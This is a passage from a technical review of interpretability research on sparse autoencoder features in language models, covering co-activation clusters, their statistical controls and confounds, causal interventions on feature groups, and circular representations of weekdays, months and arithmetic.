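For one test, they clustered the features a second time, using the cosine similarity between decoder directions as the score. They then compared the two sets of labels by their mutual information, I, which measures how much a feature's label in one clustering reveals about its label in the other. Even unrelated labels share a little information by accident, so they used an adjusted version:

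AMI = (I − E[I]) / (½(H₁ + H₂) − E[I])

Here H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two sets of labels, and E[I] is the average mutual information of random labels with the same group sizes. The result is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

For the other test, they trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict a feature's co-activation group from its decoder direction. They used 80 per cent of the features for training and measured accuracy on the rest, averaging over groups so that a large group could not dominate the score.

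Phi gave the closest match on both tests. To check the result against chance, Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of the cosine-based clustering and recomputed the adjusted mutual information. The real value was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled ones. They also replaced the decoder directions with random ones and retrained the classifier. Accuracy with the real directions was 74 standard deviations higher.

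These numbers show that the match is not due to chance, but it could still be loose. With 16,000 features, mutual information hardly varies from one shuffle of the labels to the next, so even a loose match is many standard deviations above the shuffled average. For example, if two clusterings each split the features into equal halves and agreed on 64 per cent of them, where chance would give 50, their mutual information would be about 900 standard deviations above that average.

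Individual pairs can differ greatly from the overall pattern. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two features in a different Gemma 2 2B dictionary with a cosine of 0.79 and a Jaccard similarity of only 0.09. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, another small open model, a feature for "they" and one for "he/she" had a cosine of 0.76 but never fired together in the test text. Such pairs would be expected for words that have the same role in a sentence and so replace each other. Li and colleagues computed their Jaccard scores over much longer stretches of text, in which features for "they" and "she" could easily co-activate.

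The pattern may also be weaker outside language. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examined a dictionary for DINO, a vision model. Its decoder directions included more pairs with large cosines than random directions would, which suggests clustering, but its features did not form clear groups when they co-activated.

### What shuffled labels and random directions leave open

Shuffled labels rule out chance agreement between the two clusterings, and random directions rule out the possibility that a classifier with thousands of inputs could have found the regions in any cloud of points. Both controls remove every connection between what a feature fires on and the direction it points in, so any such connection, even an uninteresting one, is enough to do better than the controls.

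A mundane explanation is that document type affects both which features co-activate and which directions they point in. Features for brackets, variable names and indentation co-activate because they all occur in code. Suppose the model also adds the same vector c to its activation on every token of code, perhaps because knowing that a text is code helps to predict the next token. The dictionary has to reconstruct c, and could do so by including a little of c in the decoder direction of every code feature. All the code features would then point slightly the same way, even if they had nothing else in common.

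A small component of c in each code feature would be enough to produce the region. Suppose c has length 1 and each code feature's unit-length decoder direction is 0.3c plus a part unrelated to the others. Two code features then have a cosine of about 0.09, and c accounts for only 9 per cent of each direction's squared length. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, an unrelated direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with c, so a linear classifier could separate the code features, at 0.3, from unrelated features almost perfectly. The region would then reflect a real but very simple property of the activations, which is whether the text is code. It would not show that the features inside the region are arranged by meaning.

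The long blocks make this explanation more plausible. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* points out that raw co-activation does not distinguish features that jointly encode one concept from features for separate concepts that tend to appear in the same text. A window of 256 tokens will pick up many features that fire together only because their concepts share a text. One could test the explanation by repeating the analysis on code alone, or by shuffling labels only among features that fire on the same types of document. If co-activation still predicted direction, document type could not fully explain the result.

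### Whether the dictionary mixes co-active concepts

The dictionary's training could also create a link between co-activation and direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied dictionaries that are allowed too few features per token. They built artificial activations from five concepts with perpendicular directions, of which two were present on average, and made one concept positively correlated with the other four. A dictionary that was allowed two active features per input recovered all five directions. They then started another dictionary with the correct directions but allowed it only 1.8 active features on average. Training added a positive component of the fifth concept's direction to each of the other four. When the correlation was negative, the added component was negative.

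The training objective favors this mixing. In a larger version with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed only five active features. The trained dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions had an error of 4.88. When a dictionary has too few active features to represent every concept present separately, it can reduce the error by combining concepts that usually occur together into one feature.

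Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B should use around 200 features per token. Li and colleagues studied the same layer with a dictionary that used 41. Some of the similarity in direction between its co-active features may therefore be due to mixing. A comparison with random directions cannot detect this, because random directions are not trained.

The estimate of 200 is uncertain. It comes from dictionaries with twice as many features, and it relies on two signs of a good setting: a low average cosine between decoder directions and good performance when a few features are used to identify a known concept. A low average cosine indicates a good setting only if the model's own directions are close to perpendicular. If the model gives related concepts similar directions, a faithful dictionary will have higher cosines.

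The most direct check would be to repeat the region experiment with more active features. Li and colleagues already used a suitable dictionary for another measurement. It comes from the same release, is for the same layer, and is the same size, but has 176 active features per token. If the match between co-activation and direction were much weaker there, mixing would be the likely cause.

A dictionary trained on a model with random weights would be another useful comparison. Heap and colleagues recommend using such baselines routinely. Code and prose use different tokens, so even an untrained model will give them somewhat different activations, and features learned from those activations might also form a code region.

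### Word analogies as parallelograms

Li and colleagues also looked for much smaller structures. If the relation between a country and its capital corresponds to a single vector, then "Vienna" minus "Austria" should nearly equal "Bern" minus "Switzerland", and the four points should form a parallelogram. If the two differences point in the same direction but have different lengths, the points form a trapezoid.

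To find these shapes, the researchers computed the difference between every pair of vectors and clustered the differences with k-means. Each cluster should contain the examples of one relation. Scaling all the differences to the same length before clustering lets the method find trapezoids as well as parallelograms.

The search found mostly noise among the SAE features. Li and colleagues therefore turned to the raw activations in Gemma's first layer, where many features correspond to a single token, and used lists of word pairs with known relations. Even there, most of the candidate shapes were far from parallelograms. The researchers attributed this to "distractor" directions unrelated to meaning. Word length was the clearest example, since "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words in one candidate shape. Other distractors had no obvious interpretation.

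They removed the distractors with linear discriminant analysis, a method that uses category labels. Here the categories were relations, such as country to capital. The method looks for directions w that make the ratio

wᵀBw / wᵀWw

as large as possible, where B is the covariance between the averages of the categories and W is the covariance within them. In the resulting projection, examples of the same relation lie close together and different relations lie far apart. The clusters became much tighter, and the parallelograms and trapezoids improved greatly.

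Some improvement is guaranteed, because the method uses the category labels to find a projection that separates the categories. How much it would improve the clustering of arbitrary categories depends on the number of examples. If there are no more difference vectors than dimensions, and none is a linear combination of the others, some linear map sends each vector to any chosen position. It can therefore collapse each category to a single point, even if the labels are random. In 2,304 dimensions, up to 2,304 difference vectors could form perfect clusters this way. With more examples, random labels would give looser clusters, but these could still look better than the unprojected data.

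Li and colleagues report no run with shuffled labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement reflects the relations themselves. A fair test would compute the projection from half of the word pairs and look for parallelograms in the other half. The method separated the relations more easily in layer 12 than in the first layer, which suggests a real signal, since there is no obvious reason why random labels would be easier to separate in the middle of the model. Still, controls of this kind can overturn a geometric finding. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues used random controls and got results similar to those of another well-known study.

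In any case, the improved parallelograms are in the raw activations. For the dictionary, the result is still the unsuccessful search.

### The spectrum of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues asked whether the decoder directions spread evenly through the space. They applied PCA to the directions and ranked the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The eigenvalues roughly followed a power law, with the eigenvalue at rank r proportional to r raised to a fixed exponent. The exponent was −0.47 in layer 12 and about −0.25 in the early and late layers.

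The hundredth eigenvalue is about 11 per cent of the first when the slope is −0.47, and about 32 per cent when it is −0.25. For the same number of random directions in 2,304 dimensions, random matrix theory gives about 90 per cent. The features therefore favour some directions over others in all of these layers, most strongly in the middle of the model.

We can't identify the cause from the spectrum, because shared components for code or prose would produce a few large eigenvalues, and so would mixing by the dictionary. Comparing layers also means comparing separately trained dictionaries, which may differ in how many features they use per token.

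Li and colleagues also measured how clustered the cloud is in each layer, but they report the result inconsistently. In the text, they describe the middle layers as the most clustered, but in the graph's caption they report reduced "clustering entropy" there, which seems to mean the opposite.

### Two subspaces in an OpenAI dictionary

In an appendix to their 2024 study, Gao and colleagues had already reported a large-scale division in a dictionary, and it had little to do with topic. They asked whether features belong to separate subspaces, with one group using some of the dimensions and another group using the rest. They looked at the encoder's vectors, which determine when each feature fires, instead of the decoder directions.

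Gao and colleagues factored the encoder matrix E with a singular value decomposition, E = UΣVᵀ. Each row of U gives one feature's profile across a set of perpendicular directions. If the features used separate subspaces, their profiles would fall into groups that don't overlap. They used a one-dimensional UMAP layout to put features with similar profiles next to each other, and two "fuzzily separated" groups appeared. About a quarter of the features lay mostly in a quarter of the dimensions, and the others lay mostly in the remaining three quarters.

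Features in the smaller group seemed to fire on a narrower range of tokens. To check this, Gao and colleagues calculated an effective number of tokens for each feature:

m = exp(−Σ aᵥ log aᵥ)

where aᵥ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token v. A feature that fires equally on k different tokens has m = k. Every feature in the smaller group scored below 100, while some in the larger group scored up to 1,000. The division therefore seems to separate features for particular words from a group that also includes features for broader contexts.

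Gao and colleagues also cautioned that differences in the length of the encoder vectors could have produced much of the apparent separation. Features in the smaller group tend to have longer encoder vectors, and longer vectors have more influence on a singular value decomposition. Scaling all the encoder vectors to the same length before the decomposition would test this explanation.

### Whether superposition can account for the regions

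In a 2024 essay from Apollo Research, Jake Mendel argued, partly from the structure of UMAP plots, that superposition alone doesn't explain where features lie. Mendel also cited feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, as evidence that a feature's direction is related to its meaning.

Mendel saw three possible outcomes. There might be no general theory, only separate explanations for particular structures such as circles and clusters. A new theory of feature positions might supplement superposition, or a different theory might replace it.

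To show how superposition might be replaced, Mendel imagined a space in which every sentence on the internet is a point and distance corresponds to difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would be close to sentences about other boats and other blue things. The points would form clusters only because the internet contains many similar sentences and the space places them near each other, so the clusters would not be the units the space is built from. If training a dictionary is a bit like clustering, it could find intelligible features in such a space even if the model does not compute with them.

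The regions in Gemma fit this picture, but they are weaker evidence against superposition than the circle of weekdays. Mendel allowed that a more sophisticated account of superposition could include the correlations between features. Li and colleagues' regions are groups of correlated features, and phi, a correlation coefficient, predicted their positions best. A version of superposition in which correlated concepts get similar directions would therefore explain the regions. Prieto and colleagues later showed that a small network trained only on which words appear in each stretch of text produces clusters for this reason. Li and colleagues do not choose between these explanations, writing that they "have not explained *why* this structure forms" and leaving its origin to future work.

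## Groups of co-active features and what happens when they are changed

The regions Li and colleagues found in Gemma each contain thousands of features. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) looked for groups small enough to inspect feature by feature, and asked whether a group can carry information that none of its members carries alone. They used dictionaries of several sizes for GPT-2 Small, and later some for Gemma 2 2B.

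Raw counts of joint firing favour common features, since a feature that fires on half of all tokens fires alongside nearly every other feature. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) describes how Clarke and colleagues instead scored pairs of features in the same layer by Jaccard similarity, then treated the scores as links in a network and looked for tightly linked groups.

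One group had features for the days of the week and another feature that depended on whether the token began with a space. GPT-2 treats "Monday" with and without a leading space as different tokens, so identifying the token requires both the day feature and the space feature. Another group tracked how far through a ten-token web address the current token was.

Clarke and colleagues also found groups that may track uncertainty about how a word is being used. Suppose one feature fires on "bank" in financial texts and another on "bank" in texts about rivers. If both fire weakly after "She walked to the bank", their joint firing could reflect uncertainty about which sense is meant. Neither feature alone would show this, because weak firing of the financial feature could also mean that the text is only slightly financial.

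Features can also fire weakly together for reasons other than ambiguity. In the weekday group, the day feature and the space feature each fired about half as strongly as the day feature did on its own, although nothing about "Monday" was uncertain. Each feature was probably reconstructing part of the same activation. The researchers thought the shape of the network might distinguish the two cases. Features that combine like the weekday ones tended to form a hub with spokes, while in ambiguous cases nearly every feature was linked to every other. The web-address group did not fit this pattern.

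### Why wider dictionaries have fewer groups

The groups became smaller and rarer as the dictionaries grew. Clarke suggests in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* that they are a phenomenon of small dictionaries with coarse features. They do not disappear, however, since *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (Clarke, 2024) reported more co-activation than chance even in large dictionaries.

Clarke suggests that feature splitting is the likely explanation. A small dictionary can describe the weekday tokens with eight features, seven for the days and one for the space, so two features fire on "Monday" with a space. A larger dictionary can use fourteen, one for each day with a space and one for each day without. Only one feature then needs to fire on each token, which the sparsity constraint favours. This removes the co-activation, although the model's activations are unchanged. The size of a group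 therefore depends on the dictionary, even if the part of the activation space it covers is a property of the model.

Clarke's two summaries differ on whether the groups are necessary for interpretation. According to the talk, only some of the groups make sense when someone looks at their features one at a time, while the project page describes features as largely interpretable on their own. The examples suggest that it depends on the feature, since a "Monday" feature is easy to interpret alone but a feature for one stretch of a web address is not.

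*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives a reason for caution in interpreting which features are active together. It reports that sets of active features combined as expected in a toy model on artificial inputs, but in ordinary text, controlled changes of meaning did not produce matching changes in the set. Overlap between sets also agreed less well with human judgements of how concepts are related than cosine similarity did.

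### Components that run through the layers

Clarke and colleagues listed interventions on groups only as a stretch goal in their project plan. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) made such interventions the main experiment in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, and built groups that extend across layers.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) compared all features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Small over 10 million tokens. This takes a lot of compute, because 24,576 features in each of 12 layers make about 6.6 billion pairs. Besides Jaccard similarity and ordinary correlation, the study measured how often the feature in the later layer fired when the one in the earlier layer did, and the reverse.

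Deng and colleagues made the problem much smaller by building a separate network for each prompt. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The capital city of China is", each preceded by three worked examples with other countries. They kept the five most active features at every token and layer, and linked two features in adjacent layers if their strengths across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. They then removed every feature that fires on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large body of text, because such features are too general to interpret. The remaining features formed connected components, which are sets of features joined by chains of links.

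Two features can easily correlate strongly over a few dozen tokens. If both fire only on the word "China", their strengths are zero everywhere else and therefore proportional, so the correlation is exactly 1. In a 30-token prompt where each of the four country names is one token, a feature that fires equally on all four has a correlation of only about 0.47 with a China-only feature, so the method does not link them. The method therefore groups rare features that fire on the same few tokens of the prompt, which will often be features for the same thing. These features do not necessarily work as a unit. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a chain of linked features may also be one piece of information carried from layer to layer.

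To find out which components mattered, the team set all the features of one component to zero and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are a token's probabilities before and after zeroing. Usually two or three components had a much larger effect than the rest.

Matching those components to concepts took some manual work because the automatic descriptions of the features were unreliable. For prompts about Spain, none of the components had descriptions that mentioned Spain. For the country questions, the team chose components based on how removing them changed the answers. For the other tasks, they merged several components that seemed relevant. The components were still consistent across prompts. For example, the main China component was identical whether the prompt asked about the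 capital or the currency.

### Removing, amplifying and combining components

Before any change, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent. With the China component removed, its top answers were the capitals of other countries, with "Madrid" at 39 per cent, followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome". With the capital component removed instead, its top answers were "the" and "China". On a prompt for the Spanish translation of "love", removing the Spanish component made the model repeat the English word.

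Deng and colleagues then tried to produce particular wrong answers. They removed the component for a country or relation in the prompt and amplified the component for a different one, setting each feature in the amplified component to a fixed fraction of its highest recorded strength. After they replaced the China component with the Nigeria one, the model answered a question about China's main language with "English", Nigeria's official language. When they changed both the country and the relation, it answered a question about China's currency with "Abuja", Nigeria's capital.

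The tasks covered three facts about 10 countries, translations of 11 words into three languages, and five transformations, such as the past tense, of 8 verbs. The prompts were worded differently from those used to find the components. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

| What was swapped | Country facts | Translation | Verb transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept, such as China or "love" | 96% | 75% | 48% |
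| The relation, such as capital or Spanish | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

For verbs, swapping the relation never made the model produce a synonym, an antonym or a past tense, but it made the model produce the first letter 81 per cent of the time. Deng and colleagues suggest that a component can favour a recognisable set of tokens, such as capital cities or Spanish words, but that synonyms don't form such a set, because almost any word is a synonym of something. Relations such as synonymy may depend more on the attention heads, which move information between tokens.

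Most country components, and all those for words and verbs, began in the first layer, so removing first-layer features for "China" and amplifying those for "Nigeria" is close to editing the word in the prompt. A model that can answer questions about Nigeria should then do so. Relation components for countries and translation were mostly in the last quarter to half of the model. The relation swaps are more informative about later computation, because they change the answer without changing the country.

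### The comparison groups

Deng and colleagues compared whole components with the single feature whose removal had the largest effect. For country facts, that feature alone had a success rate of 83 per cent for concepts, 83 per cent for relations and 75 per cent for both. The full components reached 96, 93 and 90 per cent. The other features therefore help, but one feature accounts for most of the success. Some of the gain from using the full component may come from the size of the change, since amplifying many features moves the activations further than amplifying one.

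Removing country components did little damage to unrelated answers. Accuracy was 100 per cent on the verb task and on questions about other country-fact pairs, and 93 per cent on translation. The verb components were much less specific. Removing them reduced accuracy to 73 per cent on country facts, 64 per cent on translation and 63 per cent on other verb questions.

None of these comparisons uses random features. Changing a random group would be unlikely to produce "Abuja", so such specific answers are evidence against mere disruption. A stricter comparison would use all the rare features that fire on the word "Nigeria", whether or not their strengths correlate across layers. If that group worked equally well, the co-activation network would add little to a list of features active on one word.

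The success rates also depend heavily on how strongly the features were amplified, and the team chose the strengths that maximised success. For swapping countries, success was 87 per cent when features were set to 5 per cent of their recorded maximum, 96 per cent at 10 per cent, and only 22 per cent at 25 per cent. Swapping relations was less sensitive to strength. For translation, success stayed above 90 per cent at settings from 20 to 45 per cent. The country results also held in the larger Gemma 2 9B, with success rates of 93 per cent for countries, 97 per cent for facts and 92 per cent for both.

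### Joint encoding and shared topics

Features that fire together may jointly encode one thing, as when one feature represents the day and another the space in a token made up of "Monday" and a space. They may also encode separate things that often come up together. For example, a feature for the lungs' air sacs and one for the diaphragm will both fire in a biology textbook's chapter on breathing, but neither changes what the other means.

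Co-activation scores can't separate these cases, because they depend only on counts of firings. If the day and space features have the same counts as the air-sac and diaphragm features, both pairs get the same scores. Counting over shorter passages helps, because the biology features will seldom fire on the same token. If each fires in 40 sentences of a single chapter and they share four, their Jaccard similarity is 1 when counted by chapter but 4/76, or about 0.05, when counted by sentence. Even counting by token isn't enough to separate the cases, however, because "Beijing" is both a capital and a Chinese city, and separate features could represent those two facts.

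Winnicki and colleagues deal with the problem by building two separate networks. They filtered a public dictionary of about 65,000 features down to concepts specific to a biology textbook, using books on history and geology for contrast. One network links features that occur in the same sentence, paragraph or chapter. The other links a feature in one layer to a feature in the next only if a transcoder has a pathway between them that is active on the chosen text. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict the later layer's activations from the earlier layer's. The first network recovers the book's chapters, partly because the filter already used how concentrated each feature was within chapters.

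A group of co-active features can closely match a known variable, yet the features may not jointly encode it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes four groups of 27 to 64 co-active features in a self-driving model, which correspond to left turns, right turns, and driving straight at low and high speed. The clustering did not use route or speed. But scenes with left turns also have junctions, lanes and traffic in common, and separate features for those things would co-activate even if no group of them jointly encoded the turn.

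Changing one feature while holding the others fixed could distinguish the two cases. If a group jointly encodes the position in a web address, changing one member should change the position that the rest of the model uses. By contrast, changing the air-sac feature should not affect how the model treats the diaphragm. Deng and colleagues changed all the members of a component at once, which shows that the component matters but not what each member contributes. A statistical alternative is to fit Ising couplings, which estimate the link between two features after accounting for all the others.

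Strong co-activation may also mean that the dictionary is less reliable. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) trained dictionaries on artificial data with different amounts of overlap between concepts. The dictionaries clearly recovered the true directions only when the overlap was below a critical level. Features in the most tightly linked groups could therefore be the most likely to be mixtures of concepts.

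### Evidence from the surrounding words

Another way to check a group is to look at the text around each feature's firings. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) does this for 2,048 features from a GPT-2 Small dictionary. For each feature, it takes the 30 most frequent tokens near strong activations and links those that appeared near each other at least three times. Each resulting network shows which tokens occur together in one feature's contexts, not how features are linked to each other.

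The researchers compared two networks by their patterns of co-occurrence frequencies, ignoring which tokens the networks contained. Each token started with a label based on how often it co-occurred with the others. Over three rounds, the researchers replaced each token's label with a weighted average of its neighbours' labels. They then compared how many tokens in each network had each label, and grouped features with similar patterns into the same cluster.

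The researchers scored the clusters by purity, the share of features whose type matches the most common type in their cluster. Each feature's type was mostly letters, mostly digits, mostly symbols, or mixed. Clusters based on the token networks scored 0.760, those based on decoder directions scored 0.754, and those based on a simple count of each feature's most frequent tokens scored 0.854. The count had an advantage because they also derived the types from those tokens.

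The difference between 0.760 and 0.754 means very little. None of the clusters based on decoder directions was mainly alphabetic. If symbols were the most common type in all of them, their purity is the share of symbol features in the sample, and putting every feature into one cluster would score the same. The token networks did find mainly alphabetic clusters, with a purity of 0.516. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues accordingly present the networks as a complement to token counts. Before making claims about groups of features, it makes sense to try the token count, since it may already explain the grouping.

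### Modules in models of cells

Databases record which genes work together, which gives biology an external check that language lacks. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. These two models process the genes active in a cell roughly as a language model processes the words in a text.

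Kendiukhov used pointwise mutual information to link features that were active on the same genes more often than chance. The Leiden algorithm then sorted the linked features into groups, called modules, by looking for many links within groups and few between them. This gave 141 modules across Geneformer's 18 layers and 76 across scGPT's 12. In Geneformer's first layer, the modules corresponded to processes such as cell division, immune signalling and metabolism.

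The number of modules is weak evidence of structure by itself, because the Leiden algorithm also divides random networks into groups. The number also depends on the settings. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used the same algorithm on a language model's features but kept only the strongest 1 per cent of links, and obtained 814 groups from one dictionary.

The gene databases provide better evidence. Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that most activated each feature and tested whether they overlapped with known gene sets more than expected by chance. About 52 per cent of Geneformer's features and 31 per cent of scGPT's matched at least one set. These tests apply to individual features, and testing a module would mean checking whether its members share gene sets more often than random features from the same layer.

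Interventions on single features also had fairly specific effects. Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-annotated features in Geneformer, one at a time. For the median feature, the effect on genes in its known set was 2.36 times the effect on other genes.

Genes can be active together without one controlling another, just as two features can be active together because they share a topic. Kendiukhov therefore used experiments in which biologists had suppressed individual genes in real cells. Some of these genes make transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If the model had learned which genes a factor controls, suppressing that factor should specifically change the features for its known targets, but this happened for only 3 of 48 factors. With dictionaries trained on cells from several tissues, the number rose only to 5, so Kendiukhov attributes the poor result mainly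 to the models rather than the dictionaries.

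## The circle of weekdays and months, and whether models compute with it

Groups of SAE features can form a shape that no single feature shows. In GPT-2 Small, a cluster of weekday features reconstructs a circle with the seven days in calendar order. Engels and colleagues found this circle and argued that it is a two-dimensional object that does not break down into simpler parts. They also showed that moving a day around a similar circle in larger models changes the models' answers to calendar questions. Later work found the circles in Llama-3.1-8B too, but concluded that this model answers such questions by adding in base ten.

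### When a representation needs two dimensions

Any two numbers define a point in a plane, so a two-dimensional plot may just show two unrelated quantities side by side. Engels and colleagues wanted a definition that excludes such cases. They use "feature" more broadly than "SAE feature", for any function f that assigns a vector to some of the model's inputs. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its vector into two parts, a and b, that meet one of these conditions:

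separable: p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b)

mixture: p(a, b) = w·p(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·q(a, b)

Here p is the probability distribution over the inputs on which the feature is active. In the separable case, the two parts are independent, as the latitude and longitude of place names might be. In a mixture, b is zero for a fraction w of the inputs (the δ(b) term) and nonzero for the rest, which follow another distribution q. An example is a feature for dog breeds that gives each breed its own direction. If no rotation and shift meets either condition, the feature is irreducible.

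Four equally common points at the corners of a square are separable, because each corner combines two independent yes-or-no values. Seven points evenly spaced on a circle are not, since no rotation makes their coordinates independent. Taken literally, though, the mixture condition would make even these seven points reducible, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution. Real activations are also never exact, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no definition with two indices:

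S(f) = min I(a; b)

M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²])

The separability index, S, is the lowest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. If S is near zero, some rotation makes the parts almost independent. The mixture index, M, is the largest share of inputs that fits inside a thin band, over all directions v and offsets c. With ε set to 0.1, the band extends on each side of its centre line by a tenth of the inputs' typical distance from that line. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. In tests on artificial data, M was 64 per cent for a likely mixture and 18 per cent for an irreducible feature.

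### Searching the dictionaries

The search relies on a side effect of sparsity. Two SAE features are enough to span the plane of a circle, but both would have to fire on nearly every weekday token. A dictionary can keep fewer features active by learning many directions around the circle, and neighbouring directions then have a high cosine similarity. Engels and colleagues therefore proceeded as follows:

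1. Cluster the decoder directions by cosine similarity.
2. Take one cluster and rebuild the model's activations from its features alone, skipping tokens on which none of them fires.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and plot neighbouring components against each other, such as the second against the third.
4. Compute S and M for each of these planes, average them, and rank the clusters by S(1 − M).

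For GPT-2 Small, they sorted about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and looked at plots of about 500. Three showed circles: the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century. For Mistral 7B, they trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on layer 8, obtained about 2,700 clusters and looked at about 2,000. They again found circles for the weekdays and the months, with "winter" between December and January, but no other cluster that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

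Picking plots by eye is risky because someone who looks at enough scatter plots will eventually see a circle. The researchers also published the planes in which the circles were clearest, usually those of the second and third components, since the first mostly tracked how strongly the features fired.

The calendar order is hard to attribute to luck, however. Seven points can go around a circle in 360 orders, and twelve points in about 20 million, ignoring direction and starting point. A random arrangement of the months would almost never be in calendar order, even with several planes to choose from. Engels and colleagues also found the circles without a dictionary, by applying PCA to the raw activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on calendar questions. The circles appeared in many layers, though not all.

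Selection matters more when asking how common such shapes are. In the GPT-2 ranking, the weekdays came 9th out of 1,000, the years 15th and the months 28th. The known circles therefore score highly on the indices, but eight clusters scored higher than the weekdays, and the researchers were unsure whether they had failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters. When they combined the two indices differently, the months fell to 105th, so someone who did not already know that months form a cycle could easily have stopped before reaching them.

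### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Combining every starting day or month with every duration up to a full cycle gave 49 weekday questions and 144 month questions. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10, about as many as expected from guessing.

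The interventions changed the activation on the token that names the starting day or month. The researchers first reduced this activation to its five leading principal components. They then fitted a linear map from those components to a circle, on which day number a sits at

(cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7)

or the same with 12 for months. To turn Monday into Thursday, they replaced the point for Monday with the one for Thursday and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. If the model reads the day from the circle, its answer to "Two days from Monday is" should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

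They ran 294 such swaps for weekdays and 1,584 for months in each model, and measured how much the target answer's raw score, or logit, exceeded the original answer's. In the early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the token's whole activation with the one from the other prompt. At layer 8 of Mistral, the target weekday's logit was higher by 2.58 on average, a gap that makes the target about 13 times as probable as the original answer. These averages do not show how often the model's top answer changed. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

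Mistral's dictionary gave a similar result. The plane the researchers found by clustering SAE features gave a lead of 2.01, a probability ratio of about 7.5. This plane also transferred better between layers. It still gave a lead of 2.32 at layer 6, where the ordinary circle fitted to layer 8 had no useful effect.

The researchers also tested points that don't correspond to any real day, using 100 angles and a range of distances from the centre. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, which supports the view that it uses the angle to determine the day.

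However, reading a day from a circle is different from calculating by moving around it. A model could calculate that way by representing the duration as an angle and adding it to the angle of the starting day. The formula would be

cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y

and the corresponding one for the sine. Crossing from Sunday to Monday would then take care of itself. Earlier researchers described a "clock" algorithm of this kind in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, and as Kantamneni and Tegmark recount in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), others found a rival, "pizza", in some of those networks.

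Engels and colleagues had only indirect evidence for such an algorithm in Mistral. They took the activations on the last token at layer 25 and subtracted what the starting day and the duration could each explain separately. The remainder formed a clear circle of answer days. They suggested that the model might use a clock or pizza algorithm, but the circle could also appear after the model has worked out the answer in some other way.

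### Adding in base ten

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour time, and plain sums such as 6+8=. They found that for the August question the model represents the number 14, the sum of 8 and 6, which it would not need to do if it rotated from August to February.

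They first looked for where the model combines its two inputs, using distributed alignment search, which learns a small subspace of the activation that carries one chosen variable. For example, copying the starting-month subspace from "two months after April" into "six months after October" should make the model answer as if the question were "six months after April". At the last token, just before the neurons of layer 18 act, such swaps worked 93 per cent of the time for the starting month and 98 per cent for the number of months. Just after those neurons, the success rate for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, while swapping a subspace for the answer worked 85 per cent of the time. The model therefore combines the two inputs mainly in that layer.

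Feucht and colleagues then copied answers between months questions and plain sums. Copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum led the model to output 14, not 2. Across all the months questions, the model output the expected sum more than 60 per cent of the time, counting outputs that were 100 too high, such as 114. The researchers suggest that the hundreds digit may be missing because sums of months never get that large. The model also gave different outputs for 3 and 15, which would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. Even when the model had answered the months question wrongly, copying produced the right sum 63 per cent of the time.

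Copying in the reverse direction, from 6+8= into a months question, produced February. Across such copies, the model gave the expected month about as often as it answers months questions correctly on its own. This is strong evidence that the model computes an intermediate sum, since a representation of February alone would not produce 14 when copied into an addition problem, and adding 6 and 8 does not require representing February.

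### Circles for numbers

The model represents the sum on several circles at once. On a circle of period T, the number n has the angle 2πn/T, so numbers that differ by T share a position. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, uses 6 + 8 as an example. On the circle of period 2, the model adds 0 and 0 to get 0. On the circle of period 5, it adds 1 and 3 to get 4, and on the circle of period 10, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which has the same position as 4.

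Together, these three circles repeat every ten numbers, so distinguishing 4 (April) from 14 (February) requires a circle with a longer period. In plain addition, Feucht and colleagues found clear signals for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and more diffuse ones for longer periods, of which they studied 50 and 100.

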